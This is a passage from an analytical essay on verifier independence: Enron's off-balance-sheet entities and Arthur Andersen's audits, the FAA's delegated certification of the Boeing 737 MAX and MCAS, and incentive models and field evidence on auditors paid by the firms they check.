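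Enron used this exception for JEDI, a joint venture with the California pension fund CalPERS. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out, but without a new partner it would have had to put JEDI's debt on its own books. It could not find one, so a new partnership called Chewco bought the stake for $383 million. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, ran Chewco. Barclays lent $240 million of the price, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI itself advanced $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million was supposed to be the outsider's 3%.

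Nearly all of that $11.5 million was also from Barclays. The contracts used wording that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual at the time. But Barclays insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, and money with security behind it is not at risk. That left at most

$11.5 million − $6.6 million = $4.9 million,

or about 1.3% of the purchase price. Enron should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from the start. When it finally did so, the correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and removed $28 million of that year's $105 million profit.

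### A hedge with nobody on the other side

Enron used Chewco mainly to hide debt, and the Raptors, four entities it set up in 2000, to hide losses. Enron counted increases in the value of its stakes in technology and energy companies as profit, so it also had to report any fall as a loss. A company can normally hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to bear them, but nobody was likely to do this for stakes as large and hard to sell as Enron's.

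Here is a simplified version, with invented figures, of what Enron did instead. Suppose Enron owns shares in a start-up worth $200 million. It creates an entity and gives it $190 million of Enron's own shares, while an outside investor puts in $10 million, well over 3% of the total. The entity promises to cover any fall in the start-up's value. Enron then pays the entity $13 million for an option, and the entity passes that money to the investor. The investor has now recovered the original stake with a profit, but on paper the entity still has $10 million of outside money.

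If the start-up loses $100 million in value, Enron records a $100 million loss and a $100 million claim on the entity, so its reported profit does not change. But the entity has little to pay with except Enron shares, which it got from Enron, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss.

The arrangement also depends on Enron's share price. If the start-up's value falls by $150 million and Enron's shares lose half their value, the entity owes $150 million but has only $105 million. Enron then has to report the $45 million shortfall while its shares are already falling.

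In the first Raptor, Fastow's partnership LJM2 put in $30 million and received $41 million within four months, before any hedging began. The third Raptor was even more fragile, because it promised to cover Enron's losses on shares in a company called New Power, and its main asset was more New Power shares. As the share price fell, it owed more and was less able to pay. From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the charge for closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculated that without the Raptors, the figure would have been $429 million.

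### What Enron may have hidden from its auditor

Andersen's best excuse concerns Chewco. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm knew a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the cash security. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. They did find that Andersen knew about a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco and had traced it to JEDI's records. The security came out of that payment. Andersen billed $80,000 for its review and might have discovered that Chewco failed the test if it had asked one more question.

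There are other signs that Enron kept information from Andersen. When Enron bought back Chewco's stake in 2001, the contract labeled a $5.7 million item "breakage costs", and some evidence suggests that Enron chose the vague term to avoid attracting Andersen's attention. Enron may also have made unwritten promises to protect Fastow's partnerships from losses on assets it sold them. If so, these were not real sales, but an auditor could not have learned that from the contracts.

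In another case, Andersen had the information but got the answer wrong. An entity that preceded the Raptors and hedged shares in the internet company Rhythms NetConnections also failed the 3% test. Berardino admitted that the firm had made a mistake when it approved the structure in 1999.

### What Andersen knew

None of this explains why Andersen approved Enron's accounting for the Raptors. Andersen's accountants advised on the Raptors from their design to their closure and billed about $1.3 million for the work. Powers and colleagues concluded that there was "no question" that the accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. The lack of a real hedge was not well hidden either. At a board committee meeting in May 2000, Enron's corporate secretary noted that the first Raptor "does not transfer economic risk". The committee also heard that Andersen was comfortable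 with it.

Andersen had worried about Enron's accounting for some time. In February 1999 David Duncan, its lead partner on the account, briefed Enron's audit committee on practices that Andersen rated as high risk. He had written on his notes that "many push limits", but also that "we are on board with all of these". Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, and its partners mentioned "form over substance transactions" when they explained the rating.

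On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email one of them wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from the partnerships, and how much Enron kept off its balance sheet. Someone described part of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron, on the grounds that they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk. Fox News (2015) reports that Andersen also estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. A week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed Enron's disclosures and would give a clean opinion.

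Enron's directors told the senators that they had heard nothing of these doubts. Andersen (2002) in turn blamed the directors for approving the business strategy, including the special-purpose entities. Both sides have a point. Andersen told the audit committee more than once that the accounting was risky, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen recommended no change at the 1999 meeting. Its warnings were easy to ignore because it then approved the accounts.

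Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own experts, had objected much more firmly. He worked in the Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. His emails show that he raised concerns about Enron from 1999, including about the Raptors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He also questioned a $50 million gain Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 at Enron's request.

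The working papers also contain two accounts of what the firm's experts advised. In December 2000 two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Enron had the other two guarantee them for 45 days over the year's end, which kept the loss out of the annual accounts. On 28 December the Houston team wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. An amended version, dated 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, adds that the partners had said the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. Either the amendment is accurate and the team approved the arrangement against its own experts' advice, or someone altered the file to make the experts look better.

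### The shredding and the trial

On the date of the amended memo, Andersen also emailed staff a reminder of its policy on disposing of documents. Duncan reportedly told investigators that he had received the email, according to the magazine CFO. The policy was to keep final working papers and discard drafts and notes. According to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory*, prosecutors later presented evidence that many employees had not known about the policy and that the Enron team had followed it inconsistently.

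Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002. The firm alleged that he had called a meeting on 23 October, after learning of an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to organise an "expedited effort" to dispose of Enron documents (CNN/Money, 2002). Duncan pointed to executives in Chicago, who he said had used regular conference calls to discuss the need to follow the policy. Andersen did not tell staff to preserve the documents until 9 November, after investigators had subpoenaed the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*.

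In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing the SEC's inquiry, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. Its clients all had to find new auditors at once, which economists later used to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen was conscious of doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind, as Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains.

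The case concerned only the destruction of documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal settled whether Andersen's audits were honest. The law firm Perkins Coie (2005) noted that the court also avoided judging Andersen's conduct directly, although people sometimes treat the ruling as an exoneration.

### A small client for the firm and a large one for Houston

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. The $52 million total was about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so Andersen as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client.

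Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. Enron provided about 2% of Andersen's US revenue from listed companies, but more than a third of such revenue in the Houston office, according to Jere Francis's *What Do We Know About Audit Quality?* (2004). Duncan's position depended on Enron even more than the office did. A partner in that situation can gain by taking a risk that would be foolish for the firm, because he gets much of the benefit of keeping the client, while thousands of colleagues share the damage if something goes wrong.

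This explanation fits the evidence well, but it is incomplete. Fourteen senior partners chose to keep Enron, and Berardino visited its headquarters shortly before Bass lost his role there. Local offices also don't usually favour large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that auditors were no more lenient towards clients that were important to their office and, if anything, were more cautious, perhaps because a large client's failure would damage their reputation more.

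### Did the consulting fees matter?

Many people blamed the $27 million in consulting fees. In *Understanding Enron* (2002), the law professor John Coffee described one way such fees could weaken an auditor. A company that fires its auditor has to disclose it, and investors will ask why. But if the auditor also sells consulting to the company, the company can punish it quietly by buying less.

The evidence linking non-audit fees to poor accounts is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) reported that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found no consistent evidence of this when they measured the adjustments differently. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and fees for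 internal audit or for designing financial systems. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services restated less often, while those that paid more for unspecified services restated more often.

These averages may miss what was wrong at Enron. From 1997 to 2001 Andersen billed $5.7 million for work on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships. This was a small part of its fees, but the work meant Andersen had to audit its own advice. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, thought it useful to have the auditors help design complex deals from the start. This is reasonable, since an auditor who is present early can stop a bad deal before anyone signs it, but an auditor who has approved the design will find it embarrassing to reject the result. Even without any consulting, Enron would have paid Andersen $25 million a year for the audit.

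### Precise rules and weak penalties

The 3% rule probably made the Raptors easier to approve, because it gave auditors a number to check. Andersen required Enron to recalculate the percentage whenever the first Raptor entered a new hedge. To do the calculation only once, Enron dated all the hedges 3 August 2000, although it had agreed many of them in September. Shares in Avici Systems, which Enron was hedging, had also reached their highest price ever on 3 August, and the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses. LJM2 had already got its money back, so the percentage that Andersen was checking meant very little.

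But the 3% rule is a poor excuse. Chewco failed it, and Powers and colleagues thought the Raptors broke or strained several other accounting rules. The SEC's staff treated 3% as a minimum that might not be enough. A federal appeals court had held in 1969 that the critical test was whether accounts fairly presented a company's position as a whole, so technical compliance was not necessarily enough.

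Coffee put more weight on deterrence. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue people who had merely assisted a securities fraud, and in 1995 Congress made securities fraud lawsuits harder to bring and limited how much of the damages an auditor would usually have to pay. Auditors therefore faced less legal risk just as they stood to earn more from consulting. In June 2001 Andersen paid the SEC $7 million, about what it earned from Enron in seven weeks, as a penalty over its audits of the rubbish collection company Waste Management.

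Coffee's argument applies to every large audit firm, so if it is right, Andersen's competitors should have done about as badly. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, tested this with about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001. After allowing for clients' size, region and industry, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients restated their accounts significantly more often than other large firms' clients. Restatements are an imperfect measure because they include only errors that came to light, and a simple count gives Enron's restatement the same weight as a minor correction. Still, the finding makes it harder to believe that Andersen was uniquely bad.

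A later comparison also suggests that Andersen's staff were not unusually poor auditors. BYU Marriott's *20 Years Later, Accountants Burned by Enron Scandal Outperform Peers* describes a study of 199 former Andersen employees who had become partners at the four remaining large firms. They appeared to do better audits than 1,446 peers. But they may have learned from watching their firm collapse, and Andersen's weaker auditors may never have become partners elsewhere.

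Weak deterrence helps explain why auditing was generally too lax, but the Houston office's dependence on Enron better explains why the company got its way over Bass. Nobody can tell from one case how much each factor contributed.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It created the PCAOB and banned auditors from selling several other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal audit, valuations and the design of financial systems. Auditors may still sell these companies tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The committee, rather than management, must now appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. The lead audit partner must leave the account after five years, down from seven under the profession's earlier rule. An audit firm also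 can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

The Act also made it a crime to destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started yet.

Some of these rules would have made a difference at Enron, where Andersen had done internal audit work that would now be illegal. Others would probably have done little. Duncan took charge of the account in 1997, so a five-year limit would have removed him in 2002, after the bankruptcy. Enron's audit committee could already speak to Andersen without managers present. But outside formal meetings, Jaedicke rarely had any contact with the firm, and the other members whom the Senate's staff interviewed had never contacted it about Enron. Enron paid Lord Wakeham, a British director and accountant, $72,000 for advice in 2000, so the ban on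 consulting fees would have kept him off the audit committee. But he was one of the few directors who had worried that Andersen might be too close to management.

Durney, Elder and Glover found in their study of real audits that accounts seem to have improved since. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the wider research in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. The Act applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so researchers had few unaffected companies to compare them with. Andersen's collapse had also just given every other audit firm a reason to be more careful.

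The evidence on changing the audit partner is more direct. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner took over, although new errors did not become less common. A new partner has less reason to defend old judgements, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client.

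## Why did the FAA certify the 737 MAX?

Andersen depended on Enron for fees, but it was still a separate firm. Many of the people who check an American airliner's design for the government work for the company that builds it. Under a practice called delegation, the FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer decide on its behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules.

The FAA relied on delegation when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board, after software that few pilots knew about repeatedly pushed the nose down.

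### Why the manufacturer's engineers do the checking

Delegation is about a century old, and the FAA would struggle to work without it. From 2013 to 2017 the agency issued 4,173 certificates for modifications to existing designs and 10,340 new approvals for making parts. These figures come from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by aviation experts whom the US transport secretary appointed after the crashes. As Downer pointed out, the manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than FAA staff do.

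For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and supervised their work directly. In 2004 it proposed authorising whole organisations instead, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Boeing set up a unit inside the company, chose its members and managed them under procedures the FAA had approved. The members, called designees, were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing managers still influenced their pay and promotion.

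The FAA now oversaw the unit as a system and paid less attention to each engineer's decisions. Its Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing designees, or about 60 each, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

In a certification project, the manufacturer first proposes plans that list the rules that apply to each part of the aircraft and the tests or analyses that will show it complies. The FAA decides which plans to keep for itself, and is supposed to concentrate on whatever is new, complex or critical to safety. Company engineers then produce the evidence, and an FAA engineer or a designee decides whether it is good enough.

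The MAX had 93 such plans. The FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35, so Boeing did not simply certify its own aircraft. But the split changed over the five-year project as the FAA became more confident in the design and in Boeing. The FAA also based its choices on what Boeing told it early on. If Boeing did not present a system as new or dangerous, the FAA had little reason to examine it closely.

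The FAA treated the MAX as an amended version of the 737 it had first certified in 1967. It therefore examined the changes and the areas they affected, but not the rest of the aircraft.

### A small system becomes a powerful one

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. In some conditions they tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

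MCAS was first designed for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a stronger version of MCAS. A slow aircraft needs a bigger stabiliser movement for the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without any unusual g-force. MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the MAX had two.

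MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds.

A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS started again. If the pilots did not counter them, two activations could use up most of the stabiliser's nose-down range.

### The pilot as a safety device

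The one-in-a-billion target applies only to catastrophic failures, and regulators do not accept a design in which a single fault could cause such a failure. They accept about one failure per 100,000 flight hours if it is classed as "major", and a single fault may cause it. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so MCAS could rely on one sensor.

This classification depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds, and Boeing expected them to recognise it and cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

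Some invented figures show how much this assumption mattered. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once per 10 million flight hours, and one crew in 100 fails to recover. The aircraft then crashes once per

10 million × 100 = 1 billion hours,

which meets even the target for catastrophic failures. If two crews in three fail to recover, it crashes once per 15 million hours.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, two of which crashed. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia regained control only after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before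 crashing into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off.

Three flights, two of them on the same aircraft, are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if only one crew in 100 failed to recover, the chance of two crashes in three such flights would be about 0.03%.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". This was only one test, but Boeing should have followed it with more, using ordinary airline pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's later simulator tests had left out the other effects of a bad sensor. On the accident flights, the pilots faced a shaking control column and several misleading warnings while the nose kept dropping.

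### What the FAA was told

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to regulators. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a designee agreed. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training, so it had a strong commercial reason to make the two aircraft seem alike.

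In 2015, another designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 a designee raised the danger of repeated activations. Both weaknesses later contributed to the two crashes. The House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the concerns and that nobody passed them on to the FAA.

Hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned about the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

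In a June 2020 timeline, the transport department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described it. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still used 0.6 degrees.

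It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. One of them, Mark Forkner, had written to a colleague in November 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either. A company can mislead its regulator without any one employee knowing all the facts, and this may be part of what happened.

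### How the inquiries differ

The inquiries agree on many of the facts but differ on how much blame the certification system deserves. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that designees were independent enough.

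The House committee's Democratic staff wrote a harsher report. They blamed regulatory capture and argued that the rules were at fault because an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice in five months. They had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, more than enough to establish what Boeing knew about MCAS.

The evidence on pressure is less conclusive. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey was not limited to the MAX. It shows that pressure was common enough to worry about, but not that pressure changed a particular decision.

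The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over the 787's lightning protection. FAA specialists had lost a similar argument over the MAX's rudder cables, which they thought engine debris could cut. These cases suggest that the FAA's managers were too close to Boeing, but they can't explain the approval of MCAS, because the specialists who might have objected to the final version didn't know about it.

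In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that delegation does not in itself compromise safety. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that there were signs of undue pressure on designees. The panel thought that if FAA technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a closer review of this new use of the stabiliser.

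The Special Committee was much more positive, calling the certification system effective and "a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system". It asked experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a completely new certificate, and they all said no. This is plausible, because MCAS was a new feature and the FAA was supposed to examine it either way. Even so, the committee wanted regulators to examine more closely how a change affects the rest of the aircraft and how several changes add up.

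The committee's general defence of the system is weaker. It cited a fall in American airlines' fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, but both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines. It also described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its mandate was not to find fault. Its report is useful for understanding how certification is meant to work, but weak evidence that nobody was at fault.

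### Did the FAA miss the danger, misunderstand it or ignore it?

The FAA's certification engineers mostly did not know that the MCAS limit had changed to 2.5 degrees, so they could not object to it. Boeing caused much of this by describing MCAS as a minor addition and not sending documents about the change. But the FAA was also at fault, since its own test pilots knew about the change and the agency had no reliable way of getting that information to the engineers.

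Limited expertise was also a problem. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had good evidence about how ordinary pilots would react to several alarms at once, and the assumption that they would respond within four seconds came from federal guidelines. An FAA engineer who received every document might still have accepted Boeing's analysis because it followed the normal method. The international panel was more optimistic, and it may be right that one suspicious specialist would have been enough.

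Capture best explains why Boeing's designees stayed silent, because at least some of them knew the relevant facts. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four who knew about the 10-second test told the FAA. It accepted that some of the cases it documented did not break FAA rules. A designee could therefore stay silent without breaking a rule, while speaking up might annoy the managers who decided their pay. In this respect the designees resembled the Andersen partners in Houston, although the evidence that the designees understood the danger is much weaker.

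The FAA knew about the risk in the months between the crashes. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, but the order did not mention MCAS. In a risk analysis the next month, it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Officials may have believed that the reminder would protect passengers until the software was ready, but they were relying on the same assumption about pilots that had failed in the first crash.

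Without delegation, FAA staff would still have depended on Boeing for information about the MAX, and they would have needed much more expertise. The problem with delegation was that it left the people most likely to know about the danger exposed to punishment by their employer if they reported it.

### What Congress changed

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counteract it with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried to avoid.

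Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve each designee individually and give them advisers within the agency, as it did under the older system. The Act extends whistleblower protection to the employees of manufacturers and their suppliers.

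These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA was slow to apply some of them. By December 2021 it had missed a deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, according to the Senate committee.

The Act also set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against designees through their pay or lay-off ranking. It made 53 recommendations, 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

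### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that were meant to hold it in place. They kept no record of removing it, so inspectors did not know there was anything to check.

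This was a production failure, whereas MCAS was a design failure. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and did not allow an increase until October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General had examined how the FAA monitored Boeing's factories, and it stated its conclusion in the title of its 2024 report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*.

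Pressure on designees has not disappeared either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to sign off a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the designee had found that the aircraft did not comply. Boeing later paid the fine, according to *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

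### Boeing's authority in late 2026

The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. The FAA never withdrew Boeing's ODA as a whole, and in May 2025 it renewed the authorisation for three years from 1 June.

The FAA (2025) began to return Boeing's power to issue certificates on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and the agency started issuing them in alternate weeks. Over eight months, Boeing's and the FAA's inspections produced comparable findings about production quality. The FAA (2026) therefore returned the power in full for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, and said its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production.

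Comparing results from alternating weeks was a sensible test, and gave much better evidence than a promise from Boeing. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so they had a strong reason to be careful. The test also covered only the final factory inspection, which would not have prevented the MCAS crashes because the dangerous software was part of the approved design.

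The FAA's certification of two new MAX models is better evidence of whether it has changed how it approves designs. When it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) reported that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the certification of the larger MAX 10 on 20 October triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from that date to fit older MAXs with an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall warnings.

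In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). His office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule the FAA used to certify the MAX, which covers modified versions of old designs.

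## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

Boeing's designees risked their pay and promotion if they annoyed their managers. An outside verifier has no boss at the company it checks, but the company can usually replace it the next year. Financial auditors, most credit rating agencies and many evaluators of AI models are in this position.

Suppose a verifier has found a violation and will lose the client by reporting it. If it stays silent, it keeps the client, but somebody may expose the silence later. A verifier that cares only about money will report the violation if

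chance of exposure × penalty > future profit from the client.

Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $8 million in profit from a client over the coming years. If it stays silent about a problem, it has a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost it $200 million in damages and lost business. The expected cost of silence is 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million, which is more than the $8 million profit, so the firm should report.

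But one office runs the audit. Suppose the office's partners receive half of the profit from their own clients and bear 5% of the firm's losses. Reporting would cost them $4 million, while silence would cost them on average

0.10 × 5% × $200 million = $1 million.

The firm as a whole should report if the chance of exposure is above 4%, but the office's partners gain from reporting only if it is above 40%. Between those two figures, the partners do better by staying silent. Andersen's Houston office was in roughly this position with Enron.

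The model leaves out conscience and assumes that the client always leaves, but it still shows what a reformer could change. If the client can't dismiss the verifier, the verifier has no future fees to protect. Having someone else repeat part of the work also makes it riskier for the verifier to stay silent.

### Paying for silence

A client can also share the gains from a violation with the verifier. Jean Tirole analysed such deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working version of a paper published in 1986. He argues that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

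His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, for example a regulator, an inspector and a factory. The regulator can't observe the factory directly. The inspector sometimes obtains proof of what the factory is doing, and can hide the proof but not forge it. If the proof would cost the factory money, the factory can pay the inspector to claim to have found nothing.

Suppose a violation saves the factory $100,000. Bribes are risky and awkward to hand over, so each dollar the factory spends on disguised favours is worth only 60 cents to the inspector. The factory can therefore offer favours worth at most $60,000 to the inspector. The regulator can prevent the deal by making honesty worth more than $60,000, through a reward or a well-paid job that the inspector would hate to lose. It can also make favours harder to deliver, for example by moving inspectors before they befriend the people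 they inspect. These measures cost money, so supervision is worth less than if inspectors were incorruptible.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. This would be harder to prove, because the supervisor never has any evidence to hide.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives is from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors were supposed to visit each plant three times a year and measure its emissions, but the plant chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile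 plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the state's pollution control board ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. To measure the auditors' accuracy, staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which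 kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checkers found 19% there. An auditor inventing a reading had good reason to choose one slightly below the limit, because it kept the plant out of trouble and still looked plausible.

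Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

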